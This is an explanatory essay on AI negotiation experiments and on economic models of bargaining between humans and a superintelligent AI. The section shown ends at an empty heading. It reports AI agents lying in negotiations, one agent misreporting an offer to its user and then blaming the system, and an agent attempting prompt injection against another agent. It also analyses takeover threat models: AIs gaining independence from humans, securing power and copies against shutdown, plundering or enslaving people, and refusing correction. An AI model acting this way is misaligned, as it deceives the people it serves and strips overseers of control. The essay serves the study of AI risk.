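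Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, and found out which one was real only after a survey. The real market was one of the two with only Opus agents. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then handed over the goods.

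Because chance decided who got which model, Anthropic could compare how the two did for the same person, with the same belongings and instructions.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher (possibly chance) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05, against 4.06 |
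| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher (possibly chance) |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a couple of dollars mattered. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. But the agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better trading partners.

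Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that agents with tough instructions did slightly better in the sequel, while some cooperative agents took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

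### Whether people notice a worse deal

The fairness ratings in Project Deal were almost identical for the two models, even though Haiku's clients got worse prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. A split of 17 to 11 would not be surprising if the true share who prefer Opus were anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The survey could also have missed a half-point gap in satisfaction. A seller who would have taken $30 for a bike may reasonably call $38 fair, because a fair price need not be the best price the seller could have got.

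However, people outside the experiment would probably find it harder to notice that they got a worse deal. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before asking for their opinions, so the bike's owner could see both prices, whereas an ordinary seller sees only one. A tenant whose AI negotiates a rent of £1,050 has no way of knowing that a better AI would have got £1,000.

The experiment has limits. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made both models, and they were trading cheap things with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic points out that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that agents dealing with companies might face very different incentives.

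An agent can also get a poor result because it knows too little about the person it represents. One Project Deal agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. In the sequel, agents chatted with people for about five minutes and then guessed how those people would rank ten books. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that this market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information, and less because they traded badly.

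Someone who relies on an agent to report on a negotiation may not know what the deal is. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the other side offered an agent's user two hats. The agent told the user that the offer was two hats and a ball, and the user approved it. The agent then recognized the mistake in its private reasoning, but blamed the system in its next message. One example can't show how often this happens.

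### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students finishing a negotiation course at a leading American business school negotiated directly against OpenAI's GPT-5. Each side had private information about what a deal was worth to it and what it would get without one, and they could exchange messages for up to six rounds.

In a property sale where price was the only issue, GPT-5 bought from the students and took 60.3% of the surplus on average across 68 sessions. In a job negotiation with several issues, such as salary and location, the students took 53.8% across 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be chance. The students had just had extra lessons on trading one issue against another, so it's unclear whether the lessons or the kind of negotiation erased GPT-5's advantage.

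These gaps are fairly modest, but a party that takes 60% of the surplus every time will gain a lot over thousands of deals. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5, and the students were probably better prepared than most people.

Lying may help a negotiator a little. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues paired AI models with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take slightly more of the surplus. Models often lied more when they negotiated only over price. An AI judge put Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate at 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Most arguments about a price rest on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer or a deadline.

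### Capability and patience

A better model doesn't always get a bigger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a shop. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both got nothing. Only the shop knew whether demand was high or low.

More capable models made more efficient deals. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and their weakest achieved 91.0%, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models also accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to, while the best models never did.

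Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, made very efficient deals with itself, but the selling copy kept less than 9% of the surplus. Alibaba's weakest model kept 47% in the same role. Against the best models from OpenAI and Google, Qwen3-Max kept 27% as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, however, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 kept 65% when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini kept 48% when it was the seller.

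*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also reports that leading models differed by up to 50 percentage points in how they split the surplus, although all of them closed most of their deals. Liang and Xu can't say what causes such differences, but companies train their models differently. A model can also be excellent at finding good deals without being inclined to push for a larger share for its own side. If that stays true of more advanced AI, the share people get from it will depend on its goals as well as its ability.

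Patience had a much larger effect on the split. Each round of delay cut a patient party's profit by 10% and an impatient party's by 60%, and Liang and Xu told both agents both rates.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining explains why this should matter. Suppose a patient buyer and an impatient seller take turns proposing how to split a surplus. Let *b* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and *s* the seller's share when the seller proposes. The seller could refuse the buyer's offer and get *s* one round later, but after the delay that is worth only 0.4*s*, so the buyer need offer no more. By the same reasoning, the seller has to offer the buyer 0.9*b*. So

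*b* = 1 − 0.4*s* and *s* = 1 − 0.9*b*

The solution is *b* = 94% and *s* = 16%. The patient buyer gets 94% of the surplus if it proposes first and 84% if it proposes second. Neither side needs to wait, because both can foresee who would lose more from waiting.

The table compares the buyer's share in the experiments with a version of this theory that allows for the shop's private knowledge of demand.

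| | Patient buyer, impatient seller | Impatient buyer, patient seller |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 91% | 13% |
| Nine models, each against itself | 71% | 40% |
| Best models from different companies | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% |

Patience moved the split in the direction the theory predicts, but the models stayed closer to an even split. In the negotiations between copies, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's main factors explained, and capability for 8%. (Together these factors explained only about 15% of all the variation.)

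The agents' patience was a number in their instructions, so a company could tell its agent to act as if delay cost it less than it did. When a round of delay really cost the seller 30%, seven of the nine models earned more on average if their instructions put the cost at 10%. The other agent accepted that number as fact. In a real negotiation, each side would have to work out how long the other could wait, and a superintelligent AI would probably be better at this than a human. But it wouldn't necessarily be more patient. An AI that expected a newer model to replace it within a year might be in more of a hurry than the people it was negotiating with.

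### Weak buyers, weak sellers and ignored advantages

Opus's advantage in Project Deal was about as large for buyers as for sellers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for older models haggling over real products such as cars, phones and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

The study measured the discount from retail that the buyer's agent negotiated. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Compared with a match between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weak sellers earned about 9.5% less revenue, and weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. The weak sellers' profit would fall by more than 9.5%, since their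 goods cost the same.

The set-up may explain some of this. When both sides can see a retail price, the worst a weak buyer can usually do is pay it, while a weak seller can give away its whole margin. Some weak buyers still paid more than the retail price after revealing their budget when the seller asked, though they had been instructed not to reveal it unless necessary. Buyers' agents also bargained less when they had more money to spend, so a richer customer could overpay without knowing it.

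A negotiator can also fail to use an advantage it has. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People in an earlier experiment typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Three of the four models settled close to the seller's minimum.

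The researchers then varied each side's strength. A strong seller had keen buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. A weak buyer had young children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six versions when it had details of the house and its neighbours. GPT-4.1-nano's typical price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak.

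Shah and colleagues conclude that these models ignored their leverage. That is a little harsh, because the instructions gave the desperate seller the same $225,000 minimum as the confident one. If a minimum price reflects what a seller could get elsewhere, both had the same fallback. Even so, the desperate seller should have been less patient. The study didn't test people on the six versions, so it doesn't show that they would have done better. Liang and Xu's models did respond to impatience, perhaps because they were more capable, or because their instructions gave it as a number rather than a story.

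### Agreements that waste the surplus

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with two kinds of machine in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. A player who values blue at 20 cents should therefore sell it to one who values it at 90 cents. The players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps.

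The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept what they gained, and then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to every possible set of values the other players might have. When a player accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that don't fit that choice. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

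In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible surplus and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused.

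The Bayesian agents' success shows how much a negotiator can gain from inferring what others want, at least when it knows the exact structure of the game. But Qian and colleagues never put people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game, so their results don't show who would have taken surplus from whom. People might have refused the Bayesian agents' demands as unfair, or learned to exploit GPT-4o's generosity. Both language models date from 2024.

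A negotiation can also go smoothly and still end in a poor deal. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns, and their conversations read like competent negotiations. But the average deal wasted 20.5% of the possible surplus. Both sides lost value, so an observer would see no obvious loser in any one agreement. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, but they missed this in 76.6% of deals. A package picked at random from those that both sides would accept would have wasted only 3.7 percentage points more than the average deal did.

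Better models leave less of the possible surplus unclaimed. In one job negotiation that Zhu, Cui and colleagues studied, pairs of students achieved 87% of the possible surplus, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%, and pairs of GPT-5 agents 96%. People could therefore gain from negotiating with a much more capable AI even if it took most of the surplus, as long as it created enough extra. If two people split a surplus of 80 units equally, each gets 40. If an AI found a deal that created 120 units and kept 60%, the person would get 48.

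### What the fixed rules leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the number of rounds, the issues and what each side got without a deal, which was zero for both in Liang and Xu's study. These fixed rules make the results easier to interpret but limit how much a better negotiator can gain. In the house experiment, for example, no seller could get more than $235,000 from a buyer who followed instructions.

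In the earlier example of 100 units, an equal split of the surplus gives humans 60. If the AI bargained as well as GPT-5 did against the students and took 60.3% of the surplus, humans would get 55.9. If it first cut their fallback from 40 to 10 and then took the same share of the surplus, they would get 37.8.

A landlord's AI could buy the other vacant flats in the area before it raised the rent. It could also persuade the tenant that those flats were damp, or get the city to repeal a limit on rent increases. In Project Deal, an agent couldn't buy all the other bikes in the city, change who spoke next or rewrite its opponent's instructions.

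Today's models occasionally try something like this. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one, according to the same Chinese news report, an agent attempted a "prompt injection", a message written to make the other agent reveal private information. The agent was trying to take over its opponent's decisions instead of offering it better terms.

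The gap between Opus and Haiku is therefore a poor guide to the gap between a superintelligent AI and people, because both models negotiated under the same rules and had the same moves available. Under fixed rules, a superintelligent AI might gain only somewhat more than today's best models, since there is a limit to what anyone can take. Its larger advantage could come from changing the rules or the alternatives to a deal, which no agent in the experiments could do.

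## What humans could withhold or threaten

People could have two kinds of leverage over a superintelligent AI. They could withhold something it needs, or they could harm its interests. Tenants who can't out-negotiate a landlord's AI have similar options. A tenant can refuse to sign, which leaves the landlord with an empty flat that earns nothing, and a tenants' union can take every late repair to court. Mohseni built a mathematical model of how much people would gain from each kind of leverage, and of what they would have to rely on if they had neither.

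### Mohseni's model

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which we can think of as the world's land, energy and materials. How well humans do depends on their share *x* and on *s*, which measures how productive resources are in human hands:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−*s* × *x*)

A larger share always helps, but each addition helps less than the last, and the payoff never reaches 1. Before AI, humans had all the resources (*s* = 1), so their payoff was 0.632. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, perhaps through better crops and medicines, humans need only a fifth of the resources to get the same payoff.

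The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share of the resources, so an AI with a capability of 100 and four-fifths of the resources can produce 80. It produces this much only if humans get enough of the resources, say a tenth, to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get less, the AI produces only a fraction of what it otherwise would, and Mohseni calls this fraction its independence. Independence ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them.

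Four more numbers complete the model:

- Human losses: the fraction of their old payoff of 0.632 that humans lose if bargaining fails.
- AI losses: the output that humans can destroy if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
- Bargaining power: the AI's weight in Nash's rule, from 0 to 1.
- Alignment: the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1. Its own output gets the remaining weight.

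An AI with an alignment of 0 gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply or to keep them from harming it.

### What human help is worth to the AI

An AI with a capability of 100, an independence of 0.5 and no concern for people would produce 50 if it took all the resources and worked alone. If it left humans slightly more than a fifth of the resources and they kept working, it would produce almost 80, and humans would be slightly better off than before AI. An AI with an independence of 0.8 could produce 80 alone, so it would gain nothing by giving up a fifth. Exchange can therefore keep humans as well off as they were before AI only while the AI's independence is below 0.8.

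Greater capability doesn't change this limit, which depends on the fraction of output the AI would lose without people. An AI ten times as capable, with an independence of 0.5, would produce 500 alone and almost 800 with human help, so it would accept the same deals.

Even when a deal that benefits humans is possible, they may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will choose the cheapest deal that humans will accept and that keeps them working. It pays only the tenth that sustains human labour and institutions, and humans get 0.393, which is 38% less than they had before AI. They accept because refusing would leave them with even less. (This assumes that they would lose at least 38% of their old payoff if talks failed. If they would lose only 20%, they could hold out for 0.506, and the AI would have to give them 14% of the resources.)

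Such a deal can be peaceful and voluntary, as in the earlier example where humans accepted 44 units although they had 50 before AI. If an AI can outbid people for land and energy, or win a fight against them, refusing a deal may leave them with much less than they had before the AI existed.

The table applies Mohseni's formulas to an AI that doesn't care about people and that people can't harm. Humans can also lose out when the AI's position is less extreme.

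| AI's independence | Human losses without a deal | AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.5 | 17% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 19% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.44 |

Only the first row exceeds the old payoff of 0.632. Mohseni proves in general that the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power, or when humans would lose more without a deal. Rival AIs might raise the human share by competing for human help, but an AI with an independence of 0.5 would never give up more than half the resources, because human help is worth no more than that to it.

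Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values. In 62% of them, some deal could have kept humans above their old payoff through exchange alone, but humans got such a deal in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they don't estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Institutions that serve people because they need them

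People already rely on being needed in their dealings with governments and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is a large part of why those institutions serve human interests at all. People constrain institutions visibly through voting, strikes and boycotts, and less visibly because institutions can't function without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending.

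Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues see public education and wider voting rights partly as responses to that need. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order to shoot. States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, need their citizens less. They can tax little and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less accountable to everyone else.

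A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would be in a similar position. If it also paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, it would have leverage over its citizens, who would have little over it. AI companies could also outbid people for land and energy, making necessities harder to afford even as the economy grew. Companies and governments would replace people because their competitors were doing so, even if no AI wanted power.

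In Mohseni's terms, independence would rise gradually, and the other party to the bargain would be a state or a company. People might not notice until late. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones.

The oil states are only suggestive evidence. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while they have leverage may outlast some of it. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. People would keep their leverage for longer if progress stalled while AI still needed them. But AI is advancing quickly at present, and the argument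 depends only on AI eventually taking over most work.

### Threats

Once an AI no longer needs humans and doesn't care about them, humans can keep their old payoff only if they can do enough damage to it. In the worked example, leaving humans a fifth of the resources would reduce the AI's output by a fifth, so they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of that output.

Suppose humans can do 10 units of damage, perhaps by wrecking data centres, and offer not to fight in exchange for a fifth of the resources. An AI with a capability of 20 would have 10 units left after a fight and 16 after the deal, so it should make the deal. An AI with a capability of 100 would have 90 units left after a fight and 80 after the deal, so the same threat fails. The two options are equal at a capability of 50, and above that the AI keeps more by fighting.

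If an AI partly depends on humans, a smaller threat is enough. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would lose a tenth of its output without human help, so people would only need to be able to destroy slightly more than another tenth.

Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do will not keep pace with the AI's capability. This is questionable, because some threats do more damage to a more capable AI. Cutting the power to a data centre stops all the work in it, so a more capable AI running there would lose more. That threat would weaken if the AI had its own power stations, copies elsewhere, or a way to keep people from the switch. A superintelligent AI restrained only by threats would have good reason to seek all of these, because it would be better off without people.

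A threat also has to be believable. If carrying it out would ruin the people who made it, an AI that predicts people well may correctly expect them to back down.

### How much the AI would have to care

If people can neither help the AI nor hurt it, what they get depends on its alignment. By leaving humans a fifth of the resources, an AI with a capability of 100 gives up 20 units of output and raises the human payoff from 0 to 0.632. It will prefer this to leaving them nothing only if it values a unit of human payoff about 32 times as much as a unit of its own output. That corresponds to an alignment of 0.97. In general, the minimum is

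minimum alignment = (capability × share humans need) ÷ (capability × share humans need + 0.632)

| Capability | Output given up | Minimum alignment | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The minimum applies however the two sides bargain. The last column is higher because an AI with all the bargaining power stops giving once another unit of resources would be worth more to it than to the humans it cares about. It might gladly give humans a tenth of the resources but refuse to give them a fifth.

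As Mohseni points out, these numbers depend on the units we use to measure the two payoffs. An alignment of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of the AI's motives are good. The table does show that the weight on human welfare, relative to the AI's own output, has to grow in proportion to capability. An AI that cared enough about people to treat them well at a capability of 10 could leave them much worse off at 1,000, even if its values didn't change.

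This follows partly from assuming that the AI trades off care against its output. An AI might instead treat people's property as off limits, as most people treat a neighbour's garden, however much they would like the extra space. It would then have no reason to take more as it became more capable. Mohseni counts such a constraint as a form of alignment, but the formula doesn't describe it.

### Where compute, experience and prediction come in

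Compute, experience and prediction could each affect several of the model's numbers, though none of them appears in it separately. More compute raises the AI's capability, and enough copies could replace human workers, which raises its independence. Speed adds to its bargaining power. From experience, the AI could learn the skills for which it still relies on people, and would learn what terms people usually accept. Prediction would help it find the lowest offer they will take. It might also let the AI stop a strike or sabotage before it began, which would reduce the losses people could inflict.

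Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove that a more capable AI will be more independent, have more bargaining power, leave humans with larger losses if talks fail, and lose a smaller fraction of its output.

The link between capability and independence is the most plausible in the long run. An AI would stop depending on people if it could do all their work and if robots could build its chips and power stations. But Mohseni grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end. The link between capability and bargaining power has weaker support. In Liang and Xu's negotiation experiments, an agent's patience affected its share of the surplus far more than its capability did.

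The model probably understates the danger from a persuasive AI. Except in a separate result about AIs that hide how capable they are, it assumes both sides know what they would get without a deal, so the AI can't get better terms by misleading people about this.

### Would the AI always want more?

The near-perfect alignment in the table depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans who have just enough to match their old payoff. This might be true of an AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, because better methods would let it prove more with the same electricity, but probably not of one that wanted to run a single museum well.

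Mohseni tested the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable by solving the same 16,384 cases again with a goal whose value doesn't grow with capability. An alignment of at least 0.9 was required in 42% of cases with insatiable goals and in none without them. In the cases where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could leave humans with heavy losses, the typical required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51. In the worked case, if the AI's output were always worth what it is worth at a capability of 1, the minimum alignment would be 0.24 however capable the AI became. Humans without leverage therefore need some alignment either way, but it has to be nearly perfect only if the AI's goals are insatiable.

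One argument for the premise is that resources and power are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines this mathematically by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen goals would probably do. Tarsney finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the case that matters most here.

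Wanting some power is still different from wanting as much as possible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that gathering extreme amounts of resources generally serves a goal no better than gathering moderate amounts, and replies that many open-ended goals would benefit from extreme amounts. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that AIs will have open-ended goals, or that the value of each extra unit keeps rising with capability, which is the other half of Mohseni's premise.

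*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a single insatiable desire is enough to leave an AI's desires as a whole without limit. People want only so much oxygen, for example, but their desire for a better world has no obvious limit. An AI with many goals would probably have at least one like that. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to guard it against anyone who might paint it another color.

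This is a good argument that an AI would find some use for extra resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would want them much. If taking the last power station on Earth would raise the AI's confidence about the car from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, a very slight concern for people might be enough for it to leave the power station alone.

Developers might be able to deliberately give AIs limited desires. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In one example, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and it believes there is a 51% chance people will pay it as promised if it doesn't. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe not to rebel, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would settle for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day.

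With an AI like that, people would only need to make a rebellion's chance of success lower than the chance that they pay, even if they couldn't destroy a fifth of its output. The paper expresses cautious optimism about the training, but states that the method would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. An AI might also be risk-averse while it was weak and had much to lose, but become much less so after later training.

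Some desires that AIs already have may also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could promise it the score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, which would give it less reason to cheat or rebel. But satisfying its easy desires could leave it free to concentrate on any ambitious ones. Redwood Research also thinks the approach would stop protecting people once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

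### Cheap to keep

AI could make the economy so productive that humans would need only a very small share of the world's resources to live well. In the worked case, suppose that resources become more productive when humans use them as fast as the AI's capability rises. At capabilities of 10, 100 and 1,000, humans then need a fifth, a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of the resources. The AI gives up 2 units of output at each level by leaving them that share, so the minimum alignment stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.997.

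This is a serious objection to the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect, and Mohseni accepts that growth can lower the requirement. But people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. If people always needed at least a hundredth of their earlier resources to live as well as before, the minimum alignment would reach 0.94 at a capability of 1,000 and 0.99 at 10,000.

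The fact that humans need few resources also doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to support them. It would still have 2 more units of output if it left them nothing.

### Left alone

An AI that didn't need people might ignore them. In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. Barnett compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans. But if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people might have good reason to fight them.

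Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. People would then lose nothing and keep their old payoff of 0.632 without any deal. The disagreement is about how likely this is. An AI could make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the vastness of space wouldn't protect humans much, because an AI could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, and would start on Earth. Chimpanzees are endangered because people want wood and farmland, even though many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wants them dead. Similarly, hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world and lost nearly all of it to farmers and states that wanted the land.

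Barnett anticipates the comparison with wild animals and gives three reasons why people might fare better:

- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, even if they no longer contribute much to the economy.
- AIs may develop norms against harming weaker agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than a newer AI.
- People may be able to enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and so keep up.

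The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, doubts that norms would hold. Most people want to follow their society's norms, so they punish the few who don't. AIs without that motive would respect a norm only while someone could enforce it, and AIs as a group might gain by agreeing to take everything people own. Byrnes adds that a negotiated alternative would amount to extortion, on terms that would get worse as people had less to offer.

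Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create enough wealth for people to retire comfortably. That conclusion doesn't follow from growth alone in Mohseni's model. In the worked case, an AI with an independence of 0.5, a capability of 100 and nearly all the bargaining power produces 90 units with human help instead of 50 without it, while the human payoff falls from 0.632 to 0.393. Barnett could still be right if the AI's goals were easy to satisfy, or if people kept enough property and the law continued to protect it.

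People might also want more than a comfortable retirement. Mohseni considers people who also value being able to correct the AI. The better that correction works, the more it threatens the AI's own goals, so an AI with all the bargaining power will accept correction only if it cares enough about people. An AI with modest goals might provide everyone with food and housing and still refuse to let them correct it.

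Barnett's first reason is the strongest, because a chimpanzee can't offer to leave one valley in return for keeping another. People could make such an offer, but an AI that could take both valleys with little effort or loss would need a reason to accept it.

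## Whether a far stronger AI would still trade

An AI that could take everything people own might still leave them most of it, because people who expect to lose whatever they make have no reason to make much. The economist Henry Thompson uses this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) to argue that a superintelligent AI could have goals that conflict with ours without causing a catastrophe. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then works out what the AI would do as people's position weakens.

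### Punishing theft and moving away

At first, people can still punish the AI by fining it, cutting off its internet access or limiting its electricity and compute. The AI would most like to steal zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy zinc than be punished for stealing it, so it will buy if it expects punishment. The threat is believable only if punishing the AI would leave people better off than tolerating the theft.

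A superintelligent AI might be able to evade any punishment. Thompson next considers this case, supposing that several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If the local AI takes all the zinc, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI would lose much of its future income, so if it is patient enough it will take only part of the zinc. This protection works only if people can leave, and an AI too strong to punish could presumably close the border. The rivals could also agree not to compete.

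### One patient AI

Thompson adapts the economist Mancur Olson's account of dictators to a case where one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. A ruler that expects to stay in power has an interest in its subjects' future output, so it can do better by taxing them than by plundering them.

Imagine that plunder yields 100 units in the first period and only 10 in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. Taxing yields 30 every period. The AI's choice depends on its discount factor *d*, which is the value it puts now on a unit it will get next period. Taxing is worth 30 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total, and plunder is worth 100 + 10*d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

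*d* × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 30

so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and plunder 190. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and plunder 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it doesn't age and can keep backups of itself. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the near future, to stop them from seeking power. If Thompson is right, that could backfire. A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate, so that people would feel safe producing more.

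But an AI that could live forever might still value gains now much more than gains later. If it could invest what it took and earn 30% a year, a unit next year would be worth only 1/1.3, or 0.77, of a unit now, and the AI would choose plunder. It would also choose plunder if it saw a 25% chance each year that a newer AI would replace it.

What the AI can get after plundering matters even more. The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only that one.

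| AI's income per period after plunder | Discount factor at which it starts to tax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None: it always plunders |

Thompson assumes that plundering leaves the AI with less future income than taxing would. That makes sense if only people can work the mines. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with robots for 30 units a period or more, no amount of patience on its part would protect the owners.

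People could also live very badly under an AI that taxed them. Thompson applies the same model to slavery and concludes that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education whenever this increased what it could take from them. Its self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty, but it wouldn't stop the AI from being cruel when that was profitable or help anyone who cost more to keep than they produced.

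### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had uncertain claims on the same people, so that none could count on being there to tax them later. Such an AI will steal whatever it finds, but it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. People can therefore protect themselves by producing only enough for their own use, and an AI that wants more has to pay them first. Thompson bases this argument on the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

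Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 50 units to the AI after subtracting the price, and the AI could instead gain 40 units now by ignoring people. It will pay in advance if it values a unit at delivery at least 0.8 times as much as a unit now (40/50). People deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have to recover the debt. Those who trade this way get the full market price, which is better than taxation, although Thompson describes them as worse off.

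The model leaves out two things such an AI could do. It could take back the payment along with the zinc, unless it had paid with something it couldn't take back, such as a vaccine formula. It could also force people to mine by threatening to hurt them. Thompson's paper mentions slavery elsewhere, but the AI in this model can't use it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people to be unable to punish the AI, unable to leave it, and unlucky enough to face an impatient one. A further condition is that the AI has to want something people make. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but an AI that wanted nothing from them would refuse the bribe.

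### Comparative advantage

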